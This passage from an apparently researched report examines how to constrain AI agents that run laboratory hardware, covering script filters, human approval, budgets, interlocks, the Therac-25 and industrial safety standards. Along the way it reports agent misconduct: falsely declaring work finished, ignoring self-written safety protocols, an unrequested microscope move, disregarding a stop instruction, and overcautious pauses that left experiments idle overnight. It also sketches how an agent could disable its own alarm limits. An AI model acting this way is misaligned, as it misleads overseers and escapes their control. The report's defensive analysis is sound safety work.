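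Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that varies 60 times a second and disturbs the ion. In the next, harder task, the agent had to measure this field and cancel it with a coil driven by a waveform generator, a separate instrument that produces signals of any shape. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, reports that coherence time rose from about 180 microseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds. Coherence time is how long the ion keeps the phase that quantum experiments depend on.

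The improvement is real, but the first figure isn't quite a coherence time. Each measurement starts at a random point in the mains cycle, so the field shifts the ion's frequency by a different amount each time. Averaging many measurements cancels the signal at around 180 microseconds, even though the ion has kept its phase in each one. The signal later returns, which it would not do if the ion had lost its phase. The shift reached about 2.1 kilohertz, which fits this explanation, because a pure sine wave of that amplitude would first bring the average to zero after 182 microseconds.

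With the agent's waveform, the measured coherence time was 1,483 ± 73 microseconds. Starting every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, without any cancellation, gave 1,497 microseconds. The agent therefore only matched an established technique, but its method has the advantage that the experiment no longer has to wait for the right point in the cycle.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent needed considerable help from the operator. It started by adjusting the size and timing of the whole waveform. This could not fully work, because the coil and amplifier delay each component of the signal by a different amount, but the agent kept refining the same two settings and repeatedly declared the job finished. The operator had to tell it to treat the components separately. The operator also chose the quantity to optimise and noticed errors in the curve fits that would have made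 the coherence time look too long.

When Wang and colleagues later asked the model the same questions in a fresh conversation, it answered them correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but could not tell when its approach had stopped working, perhaps because the long conversation kept it committed to that approach. The evidence comes from one campaign, so the conclusion may not hold for other models or tasks.

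### What the filter leaves to people

None of those mistakes exceeded a bound, so the filter let them through. Wang and colleagues designed it to protect the equipment, not to check whether an experiment makes sense. A script can stay within every limit and still measure nothing useful. They expect the agent to discover most such errors from its results, which is reasonable when a failed run takes a few minutes of laser time but less reasonable when it uses up a sample.

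The filter also can't verify operations that depend on a live measurement, because the simulator follows only one possible result. If a measurement also determines how many times a loop repeats, no check made beforehand can guarantee in general that the loop will end. The agent therefore can't write programs that correct an ion mid-run based on a measurement, even though many advanced quantum experiments need such corrections.

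Everything else depends on the operator's bounds. If several channels feed one beam, the operator has to set a limit on their combined power, because the filter does not calculate one from the individual limits. When the operator tightens a bound, scripts that passed under the old one stay approved until the operator clears them. Wang and colleagues are not quite consistent about devices without bounds. They describe the filter as blocking these, but elsewhere list undeclared devices as outside its protection. An owner who copies the design should test this case before relying on it.

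The automatic check also can't evaluate calls to the waveform generator, because the simulator has no model of it. Only a person can approve those calls, so the project's best-known result depended on human approval as well as on the automatic check.

### Parts the agent cannot use

The laboratory kept the agent from controlling its most hazardous equipment, a valve and an oven. The valve lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a calcium ion as the first step in making the molecule. The filter rejects any script that contains commands to the valve or its high-voltage supply. The oven, which produces atoms for the trap, has its own power supply on a separate cable, and the agent has no interface to it.

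Bounds would be a poor safeguard for either the valve or the oven. How much oxygen is acceptable depends on what is in the chamber and what the experiment needs next, and no command can remove the gas immediately. The agent also loses little without access to them, since people need them mainly to prepare the ions, not during the thousands of measurements that follow.

Leaving out the interface is the stronger of the two methods. The ban on the valve works only as long as the filter recognises the command and the operator's settings are right. A mistake in the filter has no effect on the oven, because the agent has no interface to it. Both methods are stronger than withholding the documentation, as AILA's developers did, because an agent may still guess a command it has not read about.

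The agent needs a person's approval for some actions that fall between the banned devices and the automatic checks. One is switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, which drops every ion in the trap, so the laboratory has to load new ones. As with the pipetting robot, people should decide whether to take steps that can't be undone.

### Reviewing the whole plan

Checking calls one at a time gives a reviewer little idea of where the agent is heading. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the agent software behind the assistant at the Advanced Light Source, the accelerator in Berkeley. Before calling any tool, the software produces a complete plan that shows each step and the earlier results it needs. With plan review switched on, an operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything on the accelerator changes.

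Hellert and colleagues contrast this with agents that decide each step after seeing the result of the last. Such an agent can lose sight of the goal or overlook a dependency, and a person has few natural points to intervene before something expensive happens. An operator who can see the whole plan can notice that step 2 makes sense on its own but would make step 7 dangerous.

Plans have the opposite weakness, because the agent writes them before it has any results. "Adjust the magnet until the beam is centred" may be a sensible step, but it doesn't tell the operator how far the magnet will move. If something unexpected happens, the agent can also make a new plan, which the operator then has to review because the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

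A plan is also only a statement of what the agent will do. For example, approving the safety protocols that Claude wrote in the diode trial would not have stopped it from ignoring them. Du and colleagues similarly say that an agent's plan must not replace a record of what was authorised and what was carried out. Software has to compare each later command with the approved plan, which is possible only if the plan contains actual values or ranges.

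The trapped-ion scripts are in effect plans that meet this condition, because they contain every step and the approval covers the exact text that will run. But a person may find a hundred lines of code harder to judge than a plan in ordinary language. The table shows how the three kinds of review apply to some typical mistakes.

| Mistake | Bounds on each call | Simulation of the whole script | Person reading the plan |
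|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting the stage to 95 degrees | Refused | Refused | Probably noticed |
| A hundred permitted exposures of one spot | Allowed | Refused if someone set a limit on the total | Noticed if the plan shows the total |
| Mixing liquids without fetching a beaker | Allowed | Refused only if the simulator includes the beaker | Probably noticed |
| Reacting badly to a reading during the run | Allowed if the value is in range | Outside what it can check | Not in the plan yet |
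| Optimising the wrong quantity | Allowed | Allowed | An expert may notice |

Osprey offers an optional review of the plan, and the facility's policy requires human approval for any operation that writes to the control system. The software saves its state while it waits, so it can continue from the same point after the operator answers. The accelerator may have changed in the meantime, so the agent should take new readings before it continues.

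### What the approver has to see

A human approver can catch mistakes that no automatic check covers, but only with the right information. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* asks whether approvers receive the relevant evidence, have time to evaluate it, understand the alternatives and can actually refuse.

Suppose the agent asks to heat a plate. The request "write 80 to the heater setpoint" is accurate but almost useless to an approver. A better request would be: "Heat the block to 80 °C for ten minutes. The block holds plate 4, which contains the only copy of sample B. Heating cannot be reversed. If you refuse, the plate stays at 4 °C." An approver can answer that in a few seconds, and one who knows sample B is sensitive to heat will refuse.

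As far as possible, the gateway should write the summary in the approval request from the command and its own record of what is on the deck. If the agent writes the summary and is wrong about which plate is on the block, the request will repeat the mistake, and the approver will have no way to notice it. A camera image next to the text would also help, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

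How often the system requests approval matters as much as what it shows. Angelopoulos and colleagues require approval for every action that changes something, a rule that is easy to understand but produces many requests. If each request took 30 seconds to read properly, the 96 approvals needed to fill a standard plate would take 48 minutes. Long before the end, most people would start clicking "approve" without reading, and they would approve a dangerous request along with the rest.

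*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls this approving by reflex. The risk is plausible, but none of the laboratory trials measured how often it happens. A laboratory could measure this by occasionally inserting a request that the approver should refuse, with the gateway set to block it even if it is approved.

### Waiting for someone who is not there

At QuEra, by contrast, according to noze, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. The agent worked overnight, when nobody was there to answer, so some experiments stayed paused until the morning. The team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that is not cautious enough.

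That preference is sensible for a laser, because waiting loses only time. But the tuning run completed 363 experiments in 16 hours, so an eight-hour pause at that pace means about 180 fewer experiments. QuEra's own article describes the unattended nights but doesn't mention the pauses, so it's unclear how many nights they affected.

These pauses also came from the agent's judgement, so they are weaker than a checkpoint, which stops the command whether or not the agent sees a risk. The same kind of judgement can also lead an agent to act when it shouldn't, as when GPT-4o moved the microscope tip without being asked. An agent's habit of asking usefully supplements a fixed list of actions that need approval, but it cannot replace the list.

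One remedy is to let people answer from elsewhere. OpenAI quotes the researcher Yankelevich, whose group uses agents for routine measurements on quantum chips. The agents run for many hours overnight, and Yankelevich checks on them by phone and steers them when needed. This works well for supervision, where a late answer does little harm, but less well for approval, because the person may be asleep and the phone shows only what the gateway sends. The person can't see that a cable has come loose, for example, unless a camera is pointed at it.

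Whoever sets up the system therefore has to decide what happens when no one replies. The agent might continue with harmless work, such as analysing earlier data, or put the sample in cold storage and end the run. The approval request should also expire, because an action that was safe at midnight may not be safe at eight in the morning, after the sample has warmed up or a colleague has changed the plate. If someone approves the request after it expires, the gateway should recheck the conditions before sending the command.

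### A procedure and a budget, approved in advance

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* proposes approving a defined procedure and a resource budget before the run, and asking a person only about meaningful departures. This would address both the 96 clicks and the lost nights. It would also address a weakness of simple bounds, since a budget can limit a sample's total exposure as well as the length of each exposure.

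The trapped-ion laboratory already has a basic form of this. A person can give the agent an approval that works a set number of times, and can revoke it at any point. With an instrument like the waveform generator, the agent can then try many settings without a new request for each. The approval carries over between sessions, which is convenient overnight, but someone has to remember to cancel it when the experiment changes.

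Carnegie Mellon's repeated experiment shows what a budget would have to specify. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* treats judging the curve, using a fresh plate and changing the concentration as separate permissions, and a laboratory might well grant one and not another. A budget could allow three plates of dye and any top concentration between 50 and 200 micrograms per millilitre. The agent could then have done its second run, at 100, without approval, but it would have needed approval to use a fourth plate or change the reagent.

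The gateway has to keep count of the plates, because an agent may lose track after a restart or a long conversation. It also has to deduct each plate from the agent's allowance when the robot takes it, not when the experiment succeeds. Otherwise, an agent whose experiments keep failing could use every plate in the store without reaching its limit.

A budget works best when the units are interchangeable. Three plates of dye are much the same, so only the number matters. With patient samples, "three plates" could include the only one from a particular patient, so the laboratory would have to name that plate and exclude it. Owners also have to decide in advance which departures are meaningful, and they will miss some. For unexpected actions that cannot be undone, asking a person is still the better safeguard, even if it delays the work by a night.

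No published work compares budgets with step-by-step approval, so the case for budgets rests mostly on arithmetic and common sense. That case is strong for cheap, repetitive work, because a person can think carefully about two requests a night but hardly about 96 per plate.

A budget that lets an agent repeat an experiment also lets it choose among the results. Suppose a substance has no effect, but random variation gives an acceptable-looking curve 10% of the time. An agent that may use three plates and stops at the first good curve will find one 27% of the time. Carnegie Mellon's agent had a legitimate reason to repeat its run, since the strongest wells had saturated the reader. To distinguish justified repeats from attempts to get a better-looking result, the procedure should list the acceptable reasons for a repeat before the run starts, and the gateway should keep the data from every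 discarded plate.

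## Where should the interlocks live?

The bounds, budgets and approvals described so far mostly depend on the gateway. They stop working if the gateway crashes, receives a wrong reading or is taken over by someone unauthorized. For the most serious hazards, engineers therefore add interlocks, which block or stop an action whenever a stated unsafe condition holds, whoever gave the command. An owner can put an interlock almost anywhere along the path from the model to the device, and its location determines what it can sense and what can disable it.

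### One limit in six places

One possible rule for the example heater from earlier is "the heater must not pass 100 degrees." The heater warms a sample by 2 degrees a second, and the agent takes 6.5 seconds per turn.

The easiest place to put the rule is in the model's instructions. The rule can then depend on anything the agent reads, including which sample is on the block, and anyone who can edit the prompt can change it. But it works only if the agent remembers it, applies it and acts in time. Du and colleagues call an instrument agent a "fallible operator" and do not count prompts as enforceable boundaries.

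A maximum of 100 for the heater setpoint in the tool definition takes effect within milliseconds and doesn't depend on the model's attention. However, it checks only the number in the call, so it doesn't limit the heater's actual temperature. Whoever maintains the tool can change the maximum, and a program that reaches the heater another way bypasses it.

The gateway can compare a command with readings from several devices, for example to refuse heating while the stirrer is off, and its administrator can change the rule. But if it reads the thermometer once a second, the sample can warm by 2 degrees between checks. Du and colleagues recommend a dedicated gateway that lets the agent read a named set of variables and write only to those a workflow needs. Neither a change to the agent's code nor a script that opens its own connection can lift this restriction. This is a strong argument for keeping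 permissions on the gateway, but permissions don't help if the agent is allowed to heat the sample and the thermometer is wrong.

The driver often runs on the same computer as the gateway, so it is about as fast and fails along with it. The advantage of putting a limit in the driver is that it applies to a technician's script that uses the driver as well as to the agent. But the driver usually has information about only one device, and anyone who can replace its files can remove the limit. That could include an agent that writes and runs code on the same computer, which is one reason to run such code under an account with few privileges, as Du and colleagues advise.

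The controller's program reads its own sensor and needs no network, and in the earlier example it overshot by only 0.2 degrees. Changing the program requires new firmware or a new PLC program, though some devices accept these over the same cable as ordinary commands. The controller also usually supplies the temperature that the agent sees, so a bad sensor gives both the controller and the agent a wrong reading.

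A thermal cut-out is a switch that opens when it gets too hot. Wired in series with the heating element, it senses heat independently, runs no program, and has to be changed by hand, so it shares almost no failures with the agent. It is not especially fast, because heat takes time to reach it. If it lags the heater by 5 seconds, the heater will be 10 degrees above the cut-out's rating when it opens. Keeping this heater below 100 degrees therefore requires a cut-out rated for less than 90.

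The table shows how each version of the limit handles four faults. The lost-link case assumes that the agent itself switches the heater on and off.

| Place | Agent sends 176, meaning Fahrenheit | Sensor stuck at 85 | Link lost with the heater on | Gateway under someone else's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Probably missed, since 176 °F is only 80 °C | Missed | Cannot act | No protection |
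| Tool definition | Refused | Missed | Cannot act | No protection |
| Gateway | Refused | Missed without a second sensor | Acts only if it can still reach the heater | No protection |
| Driver | Refused | Missed without a second sensor | Acts only if it can still reach the heater | No protection if it runs on the gateway |
| Controller's program | Refused or capped | Missed, and may keep heating | Acts | Acts, unless the intruder can rewrite it |
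| Thermal cut-out | Cuts the power if the heater gets too hot | Acts | Acts | Acts |

The stuck sensor defeats five of the six because they either rely on that sensor or don't use temperature at all. If the setpoint is 95 and the reading is stuck at 85, the controller's thermostat keeps heating, and the sample soon passes 100. Another software check on the same reading would not help. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, recommends comparing the protective system's measurement with the control system's, which requires two sensors.

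Like the other five limits, the cut-out does not prevent the earlier mistake of sending a Fahrenheit setpoint of 72 to a heater that expects Celsius. A cut-out that only signals the controller's relay will also fail if the relay's contacts have welded shut. According to HSE, the parts that carry out a protective action are often the least reliable in the chain, and a protective signal can normally act directly on the final switch that supplies the power.

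HSE also says that a protective shutdown should not reset itself without good reason. A simple cut-out closes again as it cools, so the heater could cycle near its limit all night while the agent keeps commanding more heat. A cut-out with a manual reset button keeps the power off until a person comes to check the heater.

### When software replaced the interlocks

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses that the machine delivered between June 1985 and January 1987.

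The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced from a far more intense electron beam. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the setup was wrong. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software to do this and decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware protections.

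In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The screen showed that the machine was ready, but its settings no longer matched the treatment. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

The machine then paused and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The reading was low because the radiation had saturated the machine's detectors. Pauses were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same error gave a second patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

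Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same coding error, triggered by fast typing, that is often given as the sole cause of the Therac-25 accidents. At a teaching centre in Chicago, students who edited the Therac-20's settings in unusual ways set off the error as often as three times a week. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, and the only result was blown fuses and tripped breakers. This is close to a controlled test of hardware interlocks, because the same error was lethal on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

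The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software error, so correcting the first error would not have prevented it. Leveson and Turner point out that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe.

The missing interlocks, too, were only part of the cause. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch system anyway and said its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". That September, the clinic's consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL had not fitted one by the time of the Tyler accidents. The regulator also wanted certain faults to end the treatment instead of pausing it,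 but AECL only cut the number of retries allowed from five to three.

The eventual repairs included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Hardware needs checking too. The US Food and Drug Administration found that AECL's description of the turntable interlock reversed the high and low signals.

Leveson and Turner advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Connecting an agent is a similar change, and people will again be tempted to drop old protections because the new software seems to make them redundant. The Tyler operator was in much the same position as an agent that receives a plausible low reading and a retryable error. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive.

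### Interlocks that bind the operator and the agent

A recent coating system shows how to add an agent without giving it any part in safety. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected Claude to a magnetron sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a surface as a thin film. The agent had to make mirrors with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

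The agent has no safety logic. It holds a digital key with one of three levels of access. A Read key allows 12 tools for inspecting the machine. A Recipe key adds four tools for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, which are programs for coating runs. A Manual key adds direct commands to individual devices. The agent had a Recipe key. The control software checks the key again on every command, and the owner can limit the access level for the whole installation, even for agents with a higher key.

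A recipe can still contain many harmful steps, so the key isn't enough. The control software also applies its interlocks on the path shared by the agent and the operator's panels, so an interlock that blocks an action at the panel also blocks the equivalent command from the agent. This is sensible because the owner maintains only one set of rules, and operators' everyday use also exercises the rules that restrain the agent. The vacuum system has stronger protection because a separate PLC runs it, and the control software can read its state but cannot command it.

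One small incident shows the difference between an instruction and a block. The control software rejected three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode. The agent had instructions to stop in that situation. It kept checking whether remote mode had returned instead, but the uploads stayed blocked.

Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody deliberately tried to break their safety layer. The developers of the trapped-ion filter did test theirs this way. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. The paper declares this interest and lists the software's defects.

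The interlocks are still software, and they run on the same computer as the control software and the bridge that carries the agent's commands to it. Although the interlocks don't depend on the model, an intruder who took over that computer might be able to disable them.

Interlocks also depend on a correct description of the machine. While preparing the experiment, Penkov found that the configuration swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. A recipe that matched the configuration could still open the wrong valve, and the safety layer could not detect the error. He corrected the labels before the agent's coating runs.

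The agent may not notice when an interlock refuses a command, because the tool returns success as soon as the control software accepts the request, and the refusal appears only in the event log. HSE says a protective system should indicate when it has had to act. The simplest way to do this for an agent is to return the refusal and its reason as the result of the tool call.

Some of the laboratory's limits are in a written document that the operator applies, rather than in interlocks. They cover how fast the power may rise, how thick a film may be and how long a run may last. The first limit would be easy to move into the control software because it needs only a number and a clock.

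The interlocks do not model how a film grows. The agent's first complete run coated an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor detected its absence. The next two mirrors had layer pairs about 20% too thick. Their recipe had passed the software's check without a warning, but the carbon was settling about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated.

### What is known about enforcement in MHS

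QuEra writes that the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". If so, Claude could not raise the limit on laser power by making a persuasive but mistaken argument.

"Hardware interface" could refer to several of the six places, though. Anthropic says the driver produces the file that lists which limits will be enforced, and noze assumes the driver enforces them. Enforcement in the driver would stop a setpoint of 176, but if the driver shares a computer with the gateway, it would not protect against an intruder on that computer. The protection would be stronger if the driver also stored the limits in the device's own controller. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because the specification and any written security model are still unpublished.

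If owners set the limits through an interview with an agent, a misunderstanding could produce a wrong limit, which the driver would then enforce. The owner should check the finished limits against the device's manual and test at least those where an error would be dangerous.

The main public evidence that the limits work is a Carnegie Mellon test in which the system blocked all six induced faults before any device moved. noze calls this the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the pilots. noze credits the limits in the driver, but detecting a missing or rotated plate requires a camera or another sensor, so at least some of the checks probably ran in the software that coordinated the devices.

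As calculated earlier, six successes cannot rule out that the system misses more than a third of such faults. If the checks follow fixed rules, repeating the same six tests would add little, because a rule that catches a missing plate once will usually catch it again. The larger uncertainty is about other kinds of faults. All six faults were detectable before anything moved, so the test doesn't show what happens if a plate slips out of the gripper halfway to the reader. The disconnected camera is perhaps the most encouraging case, because it suggests the system treats a missing signal as a reason to stop.

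In the test with an active emergency stop, the software detected the stop and did not try to work around it. The test doesn't show whether pressing the button would halt a moving arm, because that depends on the wiring.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found no independent security evaluation of MHS. Anthropic plans to release findings from the preview when it makes the standard public. The most useful findings would be which faults got through and how often the limits refused harmless commands.

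### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is a protective device that a person triggers, usually with a large red button. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to halt the machine in a controlled way and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine in the same way but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

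A category 2 stop works well as a pause because an arm can hold an open plate level until the job continues. But the motors stay powered, so the next command can move the arm, and an agent may send one within seconds.

Standard Bots' *Safety*, part of the manual for a robot arm, describes a category 1 stop, in which the arm slows down, the power goes off and the brakes engage. The emergency stop button stays in until someone twists it, so software cannot release it.

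Agilent explains that pressing the emergency stop button on its plate-handling robot interrupts a safety circuit and disables the motors, but its *Emergency stops* warns that momentum may still carry the arm to the end of its travel. Agilent also advises against using the button to pause the robot, because the protocol may be impossible to resume.

When several machines work together, Agilent recommends one main button that stops every device on the safety circuit. This matters with an agent, because stopping only the arm could leave a dispenser pouring liquid onto an empty deck. Some devices, such as cooling pumps, have to keep running, so the owner has to decide in advance which devices belong on the circuit.

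According to the University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety*, an emergency stop must override all other functions. A "stop" button on the agent's dashboard doesn't meet that requirement if it only sends another message through the gateway. The sputtering machine's abort command, for example, starts an orderly shutdown that takes about 30 seconds, and the command returns long before the machine is safe. If the recipe has opened a dialog box, the shutdown can stall until a person closes it. The abort command is a reasonable way to end a coating run, but it is far too slow to protect someone whose hand is in the way.

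An emergency stop also needs a person who can notice the danger. In Tyler, the operator sat outside the shielded treatment room with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken, so she did not know that the patient was in pain when she pressed the key to proceed. An agent that works overnight may have nobody watching, so automatic interlocks have to cover those hours.

### How close to the hardware?

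As the table shows, fewer faults can disable a limit that sits close to the hardware, which is a good reason to put it there. A limit there applies to technicians, old scripts and intruders as well as to the agent, and its test results stay valid when the owner changes the model. The owner can test a cut-out in an afternoon by heating the empty block and noting when the power goes off.

The disadvantage of putting a limit near the hardware is that less information is available there. A cut-out works the same way for plate 4 and plate 5, so it can't enforce "do not heat the patient's sample". A sensible rule is to put each limit at the point closest to the hardware where the information it needs is available. The maximum temperature can be set in the wiring, but limits that depend on what is on the deck have to stay on the gateway.

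It also makes sense to repeat the temperature limit in the controller and the tool, with tighter values. The tool could refuse setpoints above 85 degrees, the controller could switch the heater off at 90, and a wired limiter could cut the power before the heater reaches 100. The agent then gets a useful error message for an ordinary mistake, and the limiter rarely has to act. When it does, at least one other layer has failed, and someone should find out why before switching the heater back on.

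One objection is that crude limits block useful work, and these values rule out an experiment at 95 degrees. The diode trial is another example. With a power supply fixed at 5 volts and about 2 volts across the diode, a 300-ohm series resistor would have held the current to 10 milliamps, below the lasing threshold of about 12. The diode could not have lased in any of the 14 runs, whatever Claude did, but Claude also could not have produced 5 milliwatts of laser light in the other task.

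The owner can deal with this by making the limit adjustable by hand. For jobs that need laser light, a person on site could turn a key switch that selects a smaller resistor. An electronic limiter with its own probe would also help, because it can work to within a degree or two and leave more of the range usable. HSE expects owners to authorise, record and review every override of a protective system. Without such records, a temporary override can easily become permanent. The agent should have no way to override the limit, because a limit it could override would be only as reliable as its judgement.

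Owners of old or closed instruments who cannot alter the controller or the vendor's software can often put the limit outside the instrument. A limiter with its own temperature probe can sit between a hot plate and the wall socket. A bolted stop can keep an arm away from a shelf, and a filter can weaken a laser beam before it reaches the sample. In the earlier example of a pump that might repeat a 5 mL dose, the owner could put only 10 mL in the supply bottle, so that no number of repeated commands could overflow an empty 10 mL vessel.

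These additions have drawbacks. Cutting the mains to an old instrument can corrupt its files or ruin the job in progress, and opening the case may void its safety certification. If no outside limit covers a serious hazard, the owner can leave the hazardous function off the agent's interface, as the trapped-ion laboratory did with its oven.

The strongest objection is that a wired limit protects equipment but not the experiment, and the sputtering trial supports it. The machine was undamaged, but it coated an empty holder and made two mirrors to the wrong thickness. A switch under the holder could have prevented the first mistake by letting an interlock block the start when no glass was in place, but no switch could have detected that the carbon was settling too fast.

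For that, Penkov and colleagues relied on X-ray measurements of the finished mirrors, which a person entered in a notebook where the agent could neither change nor select them. The agent used these measurements to correct its recipe, reducing the error from about 20% to 2.3%, then to 0.8%. Like the cut-out, this check does not depend on the agent's account of what happened. But the results came back a day later, after the film was already on the glass. That is acceptable for an inexpensive piece of glass but too late for an irreplaceable sample.

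## What do industrial safety standards teach, and where do they stop fitting?

A wired cut-out can fail too, so an owner who relies on one needs to know how likely it is to be broken when the heater overheats, and whether that risk is acceptable. Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this question for decades, and two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out a method for answering it. IEC 61508 applies to electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as chemicals, oil refining and paper. Both cover functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when something goes wrong.

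The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 first edition of IEC 61511 without changes. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) combines the second edition with a later amendment. Its list of changes includes new requirements on managing change and assessing security risks, and more detailed ones on how much an owner may rely on ordinary control.

### Hazards, layers and integrity levels

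The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists the events that could hurt people, with their causes, consequences and likelihood. The analysis covers start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The team also writes down its assumptions, such as how often the equipment will fail and how much safety depends on people stepping in.

The team then assigns the protection to layers, each an independent mechanism that reduces the risk. For a heated reactor, the layers might be the temperature control, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic shutdown, a relief valve and a wall that contains spills. IEC 61511 gives priority to a process that is safe by design, for example one with too little material to do serious harm, with protective systems for the risk that remains.

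The automatic shutdown is a safety instrumented system (SIS), made up of sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state. Each time it has to act is called a demand. The team works out how reliable the SIS must be and assigns it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one reliability range for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that act often or continuously.

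| Level | Average chance of failing on a demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

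SIL 4 is rare in the process industries. Under IEC 61511, a team whose analysis calls for SIL 4 should consider changing the process or adding other protection layers.

Unless the owner builds an ordinary control system to the safety standard, a risk assessment team may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (about once in 11 years), or claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of 10 or more. Human operators are given about the same credit for reducing risk. HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to take the right action at typically 1 in 10, and at best 1 in 100 where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

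An agent that chooses setpoints is part of ordinary control, and so are most of the checks on its gateway. Under this rule, an owner could not claim even a tenfold reduction in risk from the bounds, the script filter and the budget combined, however well they did in trials. The owner could claim roughly another factor of 10 for a person who approves the agent's requests. These figures are limits on what an owner may claim, not estimates. GPT-4o departed from its instructions about 17 times in 300 attempts on the microscope, so an agent could easily cause trouble much more often than once in 11 years.

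### When the alarm stops counting

Suppose the reactor's temperature control goes wrong once a year. The alarm should then bring an operator, but this fails one time in 10. The SIS should then shut off the heat, but it fails one time in 100. The accident rate is

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one accident in 1,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose an agent runs the reactor and can change both the setpoint and the alarm limit. It misreads a procedure and concludes that the reaction should run at 140 degrees. The alarm limit is 120, so the agent raises that to 150 as part of the same plan, much as a technician might silence an alarm that is about to become a nuisance. The mistake that created the danger has also removed the warning. Given this mistake, the alarm fails every time instead of one time in 10, and the rate becomes

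1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year,

or one accident in 100 years.

This is the worst case, because it assumes that the agent causes every dangerous event and always moves the limit. If the agent does both in one event in ten, and ordinary equipment faults cause the rest, the rate is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.0019, or one accident in about 530 years. That is still nearly double the rate if equipment faults caused every event.

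The owner can easily restore the original figure by letting the agent read the alarm limit but not write to it. This restriction has to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot change it. If the agent could also reprogram the SIS, a single misunderstanding could defeat all three layers, and the rate could approach one accident a year. According to a note in IEC 61511, adequate independence requires that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to their software be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. The note dates from 2003, when the people with programming access were engineers, but it applies equally to an agent that writes code.

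### Why the safety system stands apart

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group, gives five reasons to separate the safety instrumented system (SIS) from the ordinary control system. Separate systems share fewer faults, and the owner can change the control system without touching the SIS. Assessors can validate the SIS more easily, the owner can protect it better against intruders, and engineers have less to analyse.

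Older plants often had an air gap between the control and safety systems, with separate controllers, networks and programming tools, frequently from different suppliers. Some owners then added a simple data link. In what the Association calls an integrated system, the controllers are still separate but share a network, and engineers may program both from one workstation. In a common system, control and safety run in the same controller and sometimes on the same processor.

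Each step towards combining control and safety in a common system removes a barrier between them. On a shared workstation, access controls have to prevent unintended changes to the SIS. An agent working there under an engineer's login has all of the engineer's access, including to the safety program. A common system also puts control and safety in the same security zone, so a firewall cannot stop an intruder in one from reaching the other. If the same team designs and maintains both, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

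The 61508 Association does not reject combined control and safety systems. Suppliers use different hardware and software for the two parts, independent bodies certify the result, and a common system can have advantages. But the owner then has to demonstrate that the two parts are independent, which would be obvious if an air gap separated them.

For a plant or laboratory with an agent, the freedom to change the control system is probably the best of the five reasons. Owners already change control programs far more often than safety programs, and an agent may write a new recipe every hour. If the SIS is separate, none of those recipes affects its test results. The agent can still read information from the SIS, as the sputtering machine's control software does from the vacuum system.

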